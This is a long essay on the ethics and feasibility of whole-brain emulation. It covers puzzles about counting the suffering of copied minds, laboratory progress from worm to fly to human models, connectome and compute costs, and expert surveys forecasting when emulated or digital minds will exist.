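People who doubt that copies matter can also say that nobody knows how to count them. *the ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds*, a post on an effective altruism forum, describes an "Ignore-Copies" view, on which the number of physical copies of an experience isn't well defined and therefore can't matter. Kent illustrates the difficulty with an ordinary computer. If we imagine each of its wires split lengthwise, we could describe it as several computers side by side.

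To decide when copies count separately, Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wire that is running an emulation in pain. Drawing an imaginary line down the middle of every wire changes nothing. Then someone slides a thin sheet of insulation along that line, through all the wires and components, and carries the two halves to opposite ends of the room. There are now two computers, and Bostrom thinks the second came into being when the insulation went in. Before that, if something had blocked the upper half of a wire, the current would have flowed around it through the lower half. Afterwards, the two halves would have behaved differently if someone had given them different inputs. On this test, copies count separately if they *could* have behaved differently, even if they never do.

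The test can be used to count minds. Suppose an operator runs an emulation on three machines at once to guard against faults. If the machines merge their results after every elementary operation, there is one mind, because no machine works alone for long enough to have an experience. If they compare results only once an hour, there are three minds, because each machine works alone for long enough to have experiences of its own.

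It also leads Bostrom to the strange conclusion that experience can come in fractions. The insulation could leak, letting signals across with some probability, and the leak could shrink gradually to nothing. Bostrom thinks it would be arbitrary to pick a moment at which one experience suddenly becomes two. A computer with unreliable parts might produce 0.85 of a mind. The amount of pain could fall from 1 unit to 0.3 without the pain feeling any milder, just as there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two people do.

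If the quantity of an experience can change while its quality stays the same, people who doubt that chips can feel have another reply to Chalmers's fading qualia argument. As chips replace Joe's neurons, his headache might shrink in quantity but feel the same, so he would never be wrong about how it feels. The phrase "0.3 of a pain that feels the same" may not mean anything, but Bostrom points out that unreliable hardware raises this problem even for people who deny that copying a mind duplicates its experience.

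### When copies stop being identical

Two runs stay identical only if the program is deterministic and receives the same inputs each time. To keep his Alices identical, Kent has to isolate each one from the outside world, give them the same virtual surroundings and feed them the same list of random numbers, prepared in advance. A torturer who talks to each copy, or responds to what it does, makes the copies diverge immediately. So does a program that draws fresh random numbers for each run. If someone tortures one copy and not another, the two soon differ a great deal, so the untortured copy does not lessen the victim's pain on either view.

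That removes many of the cases people worry about, though perhaps fewer than it seems. Kent imagines emulations that differ only in that, once or twice in a lifetime, a spot in the visual field is briefly a slightly different shade. A difference that small shouldn't change the value of a set of lives by much. So if a thousand identical hours count as one, a thousand almost identical hours should count as little more than one. Someone who accepts unification must either count very similar copies this way too or accept that a slightly different spot of colour can turn one agony into two.

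Extending this view to lives that are merely similar has unpleasant implications. Kent asks whether the lives of two worker ants, or two cows, are different enough to count separately, and he warns that people could use the same reasoning to dehumanise groups they dislike. Two strangers with the same kind of toothache also have very similar pains, yet nobody thinks that treating both does only as much good as treating one. The dispute is therefore mostly about automated batches of identical or nearly identical runs, and whether anyone would want to run these depends on human motives.

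### The case of John Smith

A recording raises the problem of counting in a harder form. *an ethical puzzle about brain emulation*, a LessWrong post by a user called asr, describes five things that someone might do to a man called John Smith:

1. Grab him off the street, scan his brain, torture him, and then restore his body and mind to their earlier state.
2. Run an emulation of his brain being tortured for ten seconds, over and over again.
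3. Store every step of that run on a disk, then load the steps into memory one after another.
4. Do the same with every step encrypted, after losing the key. The key is short, and only one possible key gives a valid result.
5. Do the same with a one-time pad, which is a random key as long as the data.

asr is sure that torturing and restoring John is wrong. The one-time pad must be harmless, since it amounts to writing random bytes to memory. But each case looks like a technical variation on the one before, so it is hard to say where the wrong stops.

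Commenters added thought experiments about lookup tables. In one, an enormous table found floating in space lists the state of John's brain after any given length of torture, and the question is whether he suffers if someone points a telescope at the right entry. Another uses smaller tables, one for each region of his brain or each neuron, and a machine that combines the entries.

People's answers fall roughly into three groups. Some hold that suffering happens when a machine computes each state of the brain. Others hold that each state has to cause the next. The rest hold that the sequence of states is enough, however it came about.

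| What happens | Computation matters | Causation matters | Stored states suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torturing John and restoring him | Suffering | Suffering | Suffering |
| Running his emulation | Suffering | Suffering | Suffering |
| Playing back the stored steps | No new suffering | No new suffering | Suffering |
| Playing them back with a short key, now lost | No new suffering | No new suffering | Suffering that nobody can read |
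| Playing them back with a one-time pad | No new suffering | No new suffering | Suffering, unless something marks a cut-off |
| Looking up the state that follows each state | Depends on the size of the table | Suffering | Suffering |

Several commenters chose computation. On their view, the torture in a playback happened earlier, when the machine first worked out the steps, and copying the results into memory hurts nobody. This is plausible for a pure playback, but less so when playback and computation are mixed. Suppose that at every step the computer tosses a coin and either works out John's next state or loads the same state from disk. The memory holds the same contents in either case, yet his suffering would have to start and stop with the coin tosses. Lookup tables raise another problem, because a table with four rows can do everything a basic logic gate does. If looking things up never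 counts, no computer suffers, and if it always counts, using the telescope is torture. Someone who chooses computation has to draw a line between the gate and the table in space, and there seems to be no principled place to draw it.

Requiring each state to cause the next avoids some of this. In a playback, the disk puts step 500 into memory, and step 499 does not cause it. But suppose a table lists, for every possible state of John's brain, the state that comes next. The machine's present state determines which entry it reads, and so causes the next state. The requirement then implies that the emulation suffers even though the machine only looks up entries in a huge table, which many people will find incredible.

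If causation requires that a different state would have led to a different successor, then John's pain depends on parts of the machine that do nothing. Suppose two machines go through the same steps, but one contains extra code for situations that never come up. It seems absurd that only the machine with the idle code should feel pain. A commenter cites the paper *Counterfactuals Can't Count* for this objection. One could answer that each state need only actually produce the next, as it does in both machines, but this answer conflicts with Bostrom's test for counting copies, which relies on what the two halves of the wire would have done.

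Encryption is the hardest case for the view that stored states suffice for suffering. If the key is short, the data can decode to only one thing, so John's agony could still be said to be in there, hidden. With a one-time pad, one key turns the same bytes into John in agony, another turns them into John on holiday, and others turn them into every other brain that fits into the data. If the bytes contain John's suffering, so does any large enough amount of random noise. A commenter replied that the mind is in the bytes and the key together, so destroying the key destroys the mind. This seems right for the one-time pad. But key lengths can vary continuously between the two cases, and anyone who holds the view has to explain at what length John stops suffering.

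One could respond that John matters less and less along the range. Another commenter found this odd from John's point of view. If he knows his enemies will do one of these things to him, he can ask what he should expect to feel. It is easy to care a bit less about a machine that is a bit less like a brain, but much harder to expect an experience to a lesser degree.

The three answers agree about running the emulation, which is what a torturer is most likely to do. The dispute about playbacks makes much difference to the total hours of suffering only if duplication is true. The stored steps normally come from an earlier run, so on unification any suffering in a playback would be the same suffering again and would count once. Playbacks would also need a lot of storage. asr estimated that each second would take 120 million gigabytes, assuming one byte for each of the brain's 120 trillion synapses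 and a thousand steps a second, and a commenter doubted that one byte per synapse was enough.

### Running faster than a brain

An emulation that runs at 100 times human speed goes through as many brain states in an hour of clock time as a person does in 100 hours. Bostrom and Shulman hold that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation, so that running the same program in half the time gives the same amount of experience. If they are right, a victim tortured at that speed would experience 100 hours of torture, or a little over four days, before anyone who took an hour to respond could help. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* leaves open whether objective or subjective duration determines how much an experience matters.

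The case for measuring suffering in subjective time is strong. Suppose an operator pauses an emulation mid-scream on Friday and resumes it on Monday. Nothing in the emulation changes over the weekend, and it doesn't notice the gap, so it would be very odd to say that it suffered for two extra days. But one way to run an emulation at half speed is to pause it briefly after every step. If one long pause adds no suffering, neither do a million short ones, so slowing the emulation down adds none, and removing the pauses takes none away. The argument would be weaker if speed alone could change what an experience is like, a possibility Chalmers admitted.

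Subjective time can't simply be the number of steps a machine computes. If pain were proportional to that number, an engineer could double it by making each step half as long, without changing anything the victim thinks or says. In Aguirre's *a simulacrum of revenge*, a djinn simulates a human being in order to make them suffer. The djinn discovers that it can compute the person's state at any moment without computing the moments in between. It worries about whether the person would suffer a tenth as much if it computed only a tenth of the steps, and whether a single step would be enough if the person remembers suffering in that step. Ordinary emulations don't allow this shortcut, because they calculate each step from the last and become inaccurate if the steps are too long. In the djinn's simulation, no state causes the next, so anyone who thinks causation matters can say that the simulated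 person never suffers.

### Erasing the memory

asr's first case, in which someone tortures John and restores him, is really about memory. If John walks home with no injuries and no idea that anything happened, is the torture less bad?

Erasing the memory of an hour of torture does not undo the suffering. A torturer who kills the victim at the end also ensures that the victim remembers nothing, and nobody regards that as an improvement. Suffering is bad for people while they are going through it, and losing the memory later can't make it milder.

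Resetting an emulation to a file saved before its torture removes the aftereffects. Survivors of human torture may have nightmares, chronic pain and a fear of other people for the rest of their lives, and for some of them this could be worse than the torture itself. So if an hour of human torture counts as 1, including its aftereffects, an hour of an emulation's torture followed by a reset should count as somewhat less.

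But erasing memories also makes repetition worse in one respect. A victim who remembers earlier sessions may grow numb or learn that the sessions end, while one who doesn't faces each session with the terror of the first. jefftk, in *Value of a Computational Process*, mentions that one could repeatedly run a single segment of an emulation's experience, perhaps its happiest few moments. An owner could also pick the worst. If every repetition has exactly the same inputs, the runs are identical copies in sequence, and Kent sees no compelling reason to treat them differently from copies that run side by side. On unification, then, repeating the worst minute of someone's life for a year would add nothing after the first minute, whereas on duplication it would amount to a year of torture.

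### A thousand copies

Suppose someone runs a thousand identical copies of an emulation, and each copy undergoes one subjective hour of torture. At 100 times human speed, this takes 36 seconds.

| | Identical inputs | Different inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication | 1,000 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Unification | 1 hour | 1,000 hours |

Duplication and unification give the same total when the inputs differ, unless the differences are as slight as Kent's glitches. When the inputs are identical, someone who gives duplication a 70% chance should expect 0.7 × 1,000 + 0.3 × 1 = 700.3 hours, and someone who gives it only a 10% chance should expect 100.9. So if anyone runs large batches of identical copies, those batches will make up a large part of the expected total unless a person is nearly certain of unification.

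The copies' behavior can't show which credence is right, because every copy would report the same hour on either view. The thought experiments can only show which beliefs contradict each other. One can't consistently believe that running John's emulation is as bad as torturing him, that playing back the same states is as bad as running them, that encrypting the states makes no moral difference, and that random bytes are harmless. Most people will reject the belief they find least plausible, but a commenter on Wei Dai's post doubted how far to trust such judgments, because human intuitions evolved in a world where nobody could copy a person.

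## Laboratory evidence on how close emulation is

Nobody can torture an emulated human until someone builds one, and researchers have not yet fully emulated even the roundworm *C. elegans*, which is a millimetre long and has about 300 neurons. Biologists published a map of its wiring in 1986, and researchers have been trying to build a virtual worm since the 1990s.

That record is discouraging, given that the human brain has 86 billion neurons, but Zanichelli and colleagues blame the early failures mostly on missing data. A connectome doesn't show how strongly one neuron affects another. Biologists couldn't begin to measure this across a living worm until they could switch on chosen neurons with light, which they first did in worms in 2005. The survey reports the following as of September 2025.

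| Animal | Neurons | Connectome | What the models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | Complete, with about ten datasets | Zigzag crawling towards a chemical |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing still being corrected | Holding position in a current; some eye-movement signals |
| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain, 166,000 with the nerve cord | Complete | Responses of the feeding and grooming circuits |
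| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | Firing patterns in a patch of visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the brain | Slow, averaged activity of the kind seen in brain scans |

### From worm to human

BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the most complete virtual worm. It models 136 of the worm's 300 neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and connects them to a simulated body with 96 muscles. Its crawling looks realistic, but its only behaviour is crawling towards a chemical. The team used a program to set most of the synapse strengths, which they hadn't measured, to values that reproduced the activity recorded in real worms.

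The worm also provides the best evidence that wiring isn't enough. Randi and colleagues activated neurons with light while recording the others, and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that the connectome would not have predicted, because neurons release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. The worm has genes for more than 300 of these signalling molecules, called neuropeptides, and models of the worm include none of them. The experiment therefore supports Mandelbaum's complaint that a connectome omits the chemistry, even for the simplest animal on the list.

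Larval zebrafish are transparent, so a microscope can record activity across most of the brain. One public dataset covers more than 70,000 neurons in a single fish for two hours, at about one image a second, which is far too slow to capture individual spikes, the brief electrical pulses by which most neurons signal. The laboratories that produced the dataset are also mapping the same fish's connectome, the wiring between its neurons. This would let modellers check a vertebrate's connectome against activity recorded from the same animal.

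This approach doesn't work in the mouse because light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can pick out single cells only to a depth of about a millimetre and a half. Modellers therefore simulate parts of the brain. Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute simulated a column of visual cortex with 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones, and adjusted the connections until the firing matched recordings from live mice.

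The human models are the easiest to mistake for emulations of a person. Lu and colleagues ran a network of 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs). The program generated the connections using probabilities, estimated from scans, that one small block of the brain connects to another. After tuning, the model's activity had a correlation of 0.75 with real scan signals across the cortex. The model simulates what a scanner measures, and it could not contain a particular person's memories or fears because its wiring was not copied from anyone's brain.

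### How the fly model works

The fruit fly is the largest animal whose whole brain anyone has simulated from its actual wiring. Philip Shiu and colleagues published the model, which they built from a connectome of a female fly's brain, in *Nature* in 2024. The model has more than 127,400 neurons and over 50 million synapses, but it is surprisingly simple.

Every neuron in it is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit. The unit has a voltage, which changes as follows:

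1. With no input, the voltage drifts back to its resting level.
2. When a connected neuron fires, the voltage goes up or down after a short delay.
3. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, and its voltage resets.

All the neurons have the same resting level, threshold, delay and rate of leakage. They differ only in their connections, whose strengths follow one formula:

strength of the connection from A to B = sign of A × number of synapses from A to B × W

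The sign is plus if A excites other neurons and minus if it inhibits them. The team took the signs from earlier predictions of the chemical each neuron releases, and the number of synapses from the connectome. If A makes 20 synapses onto B and C makes 5, a spike from A affects B four times as much as a spike from C.

W is the same for every connection in the brain, and it is the only number the team had to fit. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that the team found it by trial and error. They made the virtual fly's sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second and adjusted W until a neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthparts fired at about 80% of its maximum rate.

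With W fixed, they activated other taste neurons in the model, and neurons that sense movement of the antennae, to see which cells responded. They also silenced neurons to find which ones a response depended on. Then they compared the results with experiments on living flies. 91% of the model's 164 predictions were correct, and it revealed that a little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding. Shiu is also an author of the survey that reports the 91% figure, so it isn't an independent check, but the comparison with real flies is a serious test.

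The model leaves out a great deal:

- **Background activity.** Its neurons are silent until someone stimulates them, whereas real neurons also fire spontaneously.
- **Gap junctions**, which are direct electrical links between neurons.
- **Neuromodulation.** Dopamine and serotonin simply excite the next neuron.
- **Differences between cells**, such as their shapes and ion channels.
- **Learning.** The strengths of the connections never change.
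- **A body**, and the hormones and sensations that come with one.

A model this crude probably works because fly brains are so alike. Mineault, a neuroscientist, points out that their wiring varies little between flies and largely determines what the circuits do, whereas much of what a mammal's cortex does comes from learning. The 91% result in flies is therefore weaker evidence about mice and humans than it seems. The tests also mainly covered the feeding and grooming circuits, which biologists already understood well.

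Whether this model counts as an emulation depends on the level of detail one chooses. It copies a fly's internal causes at the level of which neurons connect to which, but its treatment of what each neuron does with its inputs is generic. Since the definition allows either level, people can easily make claims of emulation that are hard to refute.

### The company that claimed a fly

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems said it had connected an emulation of a complete fly brain, with over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, to a virtual body in a physics simulator, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The company said the combined system produced several behaviours. It planned to emulate a mouse within two years, and eventually a human.

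The Decoder noted that Eon had published code for the brain, but that this code built on the model by Shiu and colleagues. Eon had not released the new part, the link between brain and body. That is a serious gap, because most of the difficulty could lie in the link. A fly's brain controls its leg muscles indirectly, by sending signals to the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. The connectome that Shiu's team used covers only the brain. Other groups have already trained artificial neural networks to make virtual flies walk and fly convincingly without any connectome. So a video of a walking fly can't show whether the brain model produces the steps or only signals when a trained controller should start.

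Six months later, Mineault still called getting a full loop from sensation to movement in an intact connectome a "research-grade problem". If he is right, Eon either hadn't solved it or hadn't shown publicly that it had.

Eon's plan for a mouse looks even less credible if it means copying a real mouse's wiring. By one of Zanichelli and colleagues' estimates, twenty of the fastest electron microscopes would need about four years to image a mouse brain, so finishing in two years would take forty. Their other estimate implies at least a hundred. Only a handful of facilities in the world have several high-throughput machines of this kind, and someone still has to trace the neurons after the imaging. Eon could finish sooner by using a cheaper kind of microscope or by filling in the wiring from statistics, as Lu and colleagues did, but the second method would produce a simulation of a mouse-sized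 brain, not a copy of a real mouse's brain.

### Was anyone torturing the virtual fly?

On 3 September 2026, Google announced that its researchers, working with the Janelia Research Campus, had mapped the complete central nervous system of a male fruit fly. An earlier release was available in 2025. The map has over 166,000 neurons and includes the ventral nerve cord, so a modeller can follow signals from the brain towards the muscles. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* that by the following Monday, programmers were training versions of the map to play Doom and Super Mario 64.

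Other people made the virtual fly play the rhythm game Beat Saber or trade cryptocurrency. Some observers found this disturbing, and one Reddit user suggested that people were torturing the fly. Mineault answered that nobody had uploaded a fly, that virtual fly brains are not conscious, and that there was no torment.

A review of the available code found that most demonstrations of fly uploading didn't use the connectome to get from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber version made little use of what the fly "saw", and its creator admitted that it had learned a single track and could not play others. In other projects, either a flexible program trained on top of the connectome produced the behavior, or the training altered the connectome itself. Even an honest attempt would lack most of what makes a fly's brain work, since the connectome doesn't include the exact strengths and delays of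 the synapses or the electrical properties of the neurons.

These points are weaker evidence that nothing was conscious. A paralysed person can't turn sensations into movements either, and may still be in agony. The missing properties show that the virtual fly is not a faithful copy, so its resemblance to a real fly gives little reason to think it was conscious. But an unfaithful copy could in principle still have feelings.

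A better defence of Mineault's conclusion combines three doubts. Real flies may not be able to suffer at all. If they can, causal organisation may not be what makes them suffer. And if it is, a model with identical neurons, no background activity and no real neuromodulation is unlikely to have captured the right organisation. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that flies can suffer, a 60% chance that causal organisation is what makes them suffer, and a 1% chance that the model captured it, each assuming the earlier claims are true. The chance that the virtual fly can suffer in this way is then 0.12%. These numbers are invented, and someone who thinks wiring alone is sufficient for suffering would put the last one much higher. Still, most people who work through the steps should end up close to Mineault's "no", though without his certainty.

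Better performance in the same tests would not change this much. A bitter taste is probably the nearest thing to an unpleasant stimulus in the tests Shiu's team ran. Like an emulation's scream, a perfect prediction of every response to that taste would be evidence that the copy is accurate, but not that an accurate copy feels anything.

The episode is more worrying as a preview of how a human emulation could spread. Correcting the tracing of the earlier female brain took 33 person-years, but anyone can now download a finished fly connectome. Pinheiro (2026) reports in *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* that the compressed wiring file in one Minecraft version is about 23 megabytes. Within days of the announcement, people with no connection to the laboratories were running the connectome for fun, and nobody had to approve what they did to it. If someone ever publishes a human emulation,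 copying it may cost almost nothing, even if the original cost billions of dollars to make.

### What mapping a brain costs

The cost per neuron of mapping a connectome has fallen steeply. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money, or about $5 million in all. Recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron, or $10 million for a whole larval brain. At that rate, mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and mapping a human's 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion.

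These totals are only a rough guide, because a mammal's neuron takes more work to map than a fish's. Mammalian neurons lie further apart and send long, thin branches through the space between them. Going by the brain volumes in the survey, a mouse has about eight times as much tissue to image per neuron as a larval zebrafish, and a human about seventeen times as much. The branches also make tracing harder, because one software mistake can cut a branch off or join it to the wrong cell. Correcting these mistakes, known as proofreading, took 19 minutes per neuron in the fly. For a pyramidal neuron, a common but difficult type in the mouse's cortex, proofreading just the nearby part of the axon takes about 40 hours. At $10 an hour, that costs $400, and a commercial service might charge up to $1,000.

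Proofreading every neuron in a mouse brain at $400 each would cost $28 billion. The survey's own figure is only "upwards of $1 billion", or about $14 per neuron. The gap is partly explained by the fact that roughly three-quarters of a mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum and few neurons of any kind are as hard to trace as pyramidal cells. But nobody has proofread enough mouse tissue to know the average cost per neuron. Researchers had finished proofreading only about 2% of the neurons in the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex that they mapped.

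Software may soon make most of this labour unnecessary. In a 2025 preprint, Januszewski and colleagues reported that their system PATHFINDER raised proofreading throughput 84-fold on high-quality images. If that gain held everywhere, proofreading a neuron would cost less than $5 instead of $400. At that price, a mouse brain would cost about $330 million to proofread and a human brain about $410 billion. However, the gain is the developers' own figure, and images of a whole brain will include damaged and missing slices, which cause many of the errors. Some laboratories are also trying to give every neuron its own molecular label, so that a lost branch could be matched to its cell without tracing it all the way.

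According to the survey, imaging a human brain in a decade would require about 30,000 electron microscopes. At $500,000 to $10 million each, they would cost $15 billion to $300 billion to buy and a similar amount to maintain every three to five years. The raw images would fill at least 2 zettabytes, about an eighth of all the digital storage that existed in 2025 by one estimate, although compression could shrink them more than 100-fold.

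No laboratory could pay for this, and at present prices it is hard to imagine a government wanting to. Expansion microscopy could lower the price. It swells the tissue in a gel until an ordinary light microscope can resolve the synapses, and it can show some molecules that electron microscopes miss. But nobody has tried it on anything close to the size of a human brain.

### The computer to run it on

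A fly model fits on a single GPU. One modern GPU can also deliver the roughly 0.1 petaflops (100 trillion calculations a second) that a mouse model needs, but it doesn't have enough memory. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse model would need 1 to 2 terabytes, while the largest GPU they consider holds 288 gigabytes, so the model has to be spread over at least four to seven of them. Neurons on different chips then have to exchange signals continually, which leaves the chips idle for some of the time while they wait for data.

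If memory grows in proportion to the number of neurons, a human model of the same kind would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, or roughly 4,500 to 9,000 of those GPUs. Simulating neurons in more detail would take more memory. The human-sized network that Lu and colleagues built ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often its neurons fired. At that speed, an hour of subjective time would take about three to five days. Yamazaki's group ran a model of just the cerebellum on Japan's K supercomputer, and it was 578 times slower than real time.

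Torturing a human emulation in private would be expensive on present hardware. The torturer would need a data centre, and anyone who controls access to data centres could in principle intervene. How long that protection would last depends on the price of memory and on how much detail an emulation needs. Fly models can already run without a data centre, so they don't have this protection, though they may not need it.

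### The measurements nobody can make

More funding can pay for microscopes and computer memory, but it may not make it possible to record a whole human brain at work. Dead tissue can be imaged over years, while activity in a living brain has to be recorded as it happens. Light can't reach most of a living brain, and electrodes reach only a few thousand of its neurons at best. Zanichelli and colleagues consider a recording of every neuron in a living human brain permanently out of reach. That is a strong claim, given that the capacity of neural recordings has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, but their objection is about physics as well as engineering.

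P(built) therefore depends heavily on whether researchers can work out what a neuron does from what it looks like. They hope to learn the rules in worms, fish and flies, where they can measure both, and then apply them to a mammal's connectome. The evidence so far is mixed. The worm experiments show signals that the wiring doesn't predict. But Lappalainen and colleagues built a network with the wiring of the fly's visual system and trained the unknown properties of its neurons until it could detect motion in film clips. Many of its neurons then responded to motion much as the corresponding neurons in real flies do, although the researchers hadn't trained them to match recordings from flies. When the researchers scrambled the wiring or the signs of the synapses, the network did much worse.

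That result makes human emulation more plausible, because it suggests that builders could infer much of what nobody can measure from a connectome and a task. It would also make an emulation's cries weaker evidence of pain, because builders who can't record a person's neurons will probably have to tune the emulation until it talks and acts like that person.

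## Expert surveys on whether and when emulated minds will exist

To use the formula, we need the chance that someone eventually emulates a human brain. Laboratory results show only what researchers can do so far, so we have little to go on except people's guesses. Two surveys published in 2025 collected guesses. In one, neuroscientists gave their views on whether a brain's structure holds enough information to emulate it, and on when someone will do so. In the other, a smaller group, mostly people who study AI or the mind, gave their views on whether computers could have experiences at all.

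### What neuroscientists expect

For *What are memories made of?* (2025), Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. They contacted 273 experts on engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain, and 3,830 people whose work had appeared at COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. They offered the experts $75 and the others $20, but only 12.1% of the experts and 7.3% of the others responded, and 230 people finished the survey.

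Most of the questions concerned memory. Respondents estimated the probability that someone could in theory decode at least some long-term memories from a perfectly preserved animal brain. The median answer was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%. Respondents agreed more about the general theory, with 70.5% saying that the connections between neurons, and the strengths of those connections, are the main physical basis of long-term memory. But they disagreed about which details one would have to read to recover a memory.

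The survey counted a digital brain as an emulation only if nobody could distinguish its behaviour from the original's. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that someone could in theory make one from a preserved brain, using recordings of activity from other members of the species. With recordings from the same animal, the median rose to 62%. The 40% figure is probably more relevant to humans, since nobody can record most of a living human brain.

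Using either figure as P(built) would be a mistake, because the question was whether the emulation would accurately reproduce the original's long-term memory behaviour. Torture doesn't require that, since an emulation that remembered nothing of its original's life could still be in agony.

Respondents also gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated at least one member of a species. The medians were:

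| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

These dates are approximate because respondents had to round to a year on a list. The list went from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150, so "2125" could mean anything from about 2110 to 2137. The last two options were 2200 and "Never", so someone who expected it to take until 2400 had no good choice. About a tenth of respondents gave human emulation less than a 10% chance of ever happening.

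The dates also fit badly with the other answers. The median respondent was 90% confident of a human emulation by 2200, but only 62% confident that one could make an accurate emulation even in theory, with a complete map of the brain and recordings from it. The medians needn't come from the same people, and some respondents may have had a looser standard in mind when they gave dates. But I suspect some people answered the question about dates as if it said "assuming this is possible".

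Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues told invitees only that the survey was about the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasts for emulation couldn't opt in because of the topic. That makes the low response rate less worrying, although people who found the later questions silly may have given up halfway. The paper lists the European Biostasis Foundation among its authors' affiliations, and its lead author has written a book arguing that we should abolish death, so the team has a stake in whether preserved brains keep their memories.

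Expertise made little difference to the answers about decoding memories. The engram experts gave a median of 30% and the conference group 50%, but there were so few experts that the difference could be due to chance. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about memory, brain preservation or neural modelling also didn't give clearly different answers from everyone else. This isn't reassuring, because specialists who knew something that settled the matter would probably have answered differently. Some respondents described their own answers as "wild speculation" in their comments.

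### Whether computers could have experiences

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people a different set of questions in February and March 2025. The group included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 experts on AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. They defined a "digital mind" as any computer system with subjective experience and at least roughly a human's capacity to be benefited or harmed, a definition that could include chatbots as well as emulations.

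The median participant gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that someone will create one. The medians for particular dates were:

| Created by | Median probability |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5% |
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

Many participants lowered their estimates because a catastrophe might end the work before it succeeds. P(built) should include this risk too.

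These dates mostly concern machines other than emulations. Caviola and Saad asked which types of system could in principle have experiences, and participants rated brain simulations, which included emulations, highest. But they thought a machine-learning system, such as a language model, was much more likely to be the first digital mind.

| Type of system | Could have experiences in principle (median) | Will be the first digital mind (median) |
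|---|---|---|
| Brain simulation | 88% | 15% |
| Machine learning | 70% | 50% |
| Other, such as brain-like or quantum hardware | 85% | 10% |
| No digital mind will ever exist | – | 20% |

Participants attributed the difference mainly to funding. Companies are already investing heavily in machine learning, while large brain-simulation projects have disappointed their funders. The 15% covers only futures in which a brain simulation comes first, so it is not an estimate of P(built) either. Someone could still build a human emulation decades after the first conscious chatbot.

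The 88% is more useful, but it is too high to use directly as P(can suffer | built), because participants judged whether *some* brain simulation could have experiences, not whether a particular emulation could suffer.

The sample probably pushes the figure up as well. Caviola and Saad found participants through research groups, professional contacts and published work on AI welfare, and most had some connection to effective altruism, LessWrong or AI safety. Caviola and Saad warn that such people may be unusually ready to believe in digital minds, but add that people may also take the idea seriously because they have studied it. The groups disagreed about the chance of a digital mind by 2040. The median was about 50% among both the digital-minds researchers and the AI experts, 35% among the philosophers and other academics, and 15% among the forecasters. Predicting dates accurately is the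 forecasters' job, but there were only seven of them, too few to settle anything.

A broader survey of philosophers gives some idea of how unusual the sample might be. According to Caviola and Saad, 36% of philosophers of mind in a 2020 survey accepted or leaned towards functionalism about consciousness, more than supported any other view. This isn't a 36% credence that emulations could be conscious, since philosophers who favour another theory may still think they could be, as Chalmers does because of his principle about the laws of nature. But it's hard to see how a profession so divided over theories of consciousness could justify 88%.

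A larger survey gave similar dates for AI. Caviola and Saad report that Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the US public when AI systems would have subjective experience. The researchers' median probability was 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100, and the public's was 30% and 60%. So the dates in the smaller survey don't depend entirely on its unusual participants. However, the larger survey didn't explicitly include brain simulations, and the agreement between AI researchers and the public may only mean that both groups have little evidence.

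### Whether digital minds would be happy, and whether to wait

Caviola and Saad also asked whether the combined welfare of all digital minds, ten years after the first, would be positive or negative. On a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), the median was 5 and the mean 4.4, and about a fifth of those who answered expected it to be negative. Optimists thought developers would design digital minds to be happy, perhaps because happy ones would work better. Pessimists expected people to treat them as tools or entertainment, with no law to protect them.

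We can learn little from this about the torture of emulations. Participants had to assume that the first digital mind was a machine-learning system created by 2040. Developers may be able to choose what such a system enjoys, whereas a faithful emulation inherits the original's capacity for pain. A positive total could also include a great deal of torture, just as a country where most people have good lives can have terrible prisons.

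Participants leaned towards a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040, leaving aside whether anyone could enforce it. The median answer was 5 on a scale where 7 meant "definitely good", and 8 of the 65 who answered thought it would be bad. Supporters wanted time to study digital minds and build institutions for them. The most interesting objection was that computers would keep improving during the pause, so people could create far more minds at once when it ended, without first learning from a small number. A pause until 2040 might make no difference to emulations, because few forecasters expect any by then.

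### Other forecasts for a human emulation

Forecasters outside neuroscience expect emulation sooner than the neuroscientists do. By October 2025, 173 people had contributed forecasts to *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) on the forecasting site Metaculus, and their median was November 2073. A month earlier, a related Metaculus page, *If a whole human brain is successfully emulated by 2100* (2019), showed a median of March 2073 and a range from December 2041 to 2204. Metaculus may not settle the question until 2300, so most of these forecasters may never learn how accurate they were.

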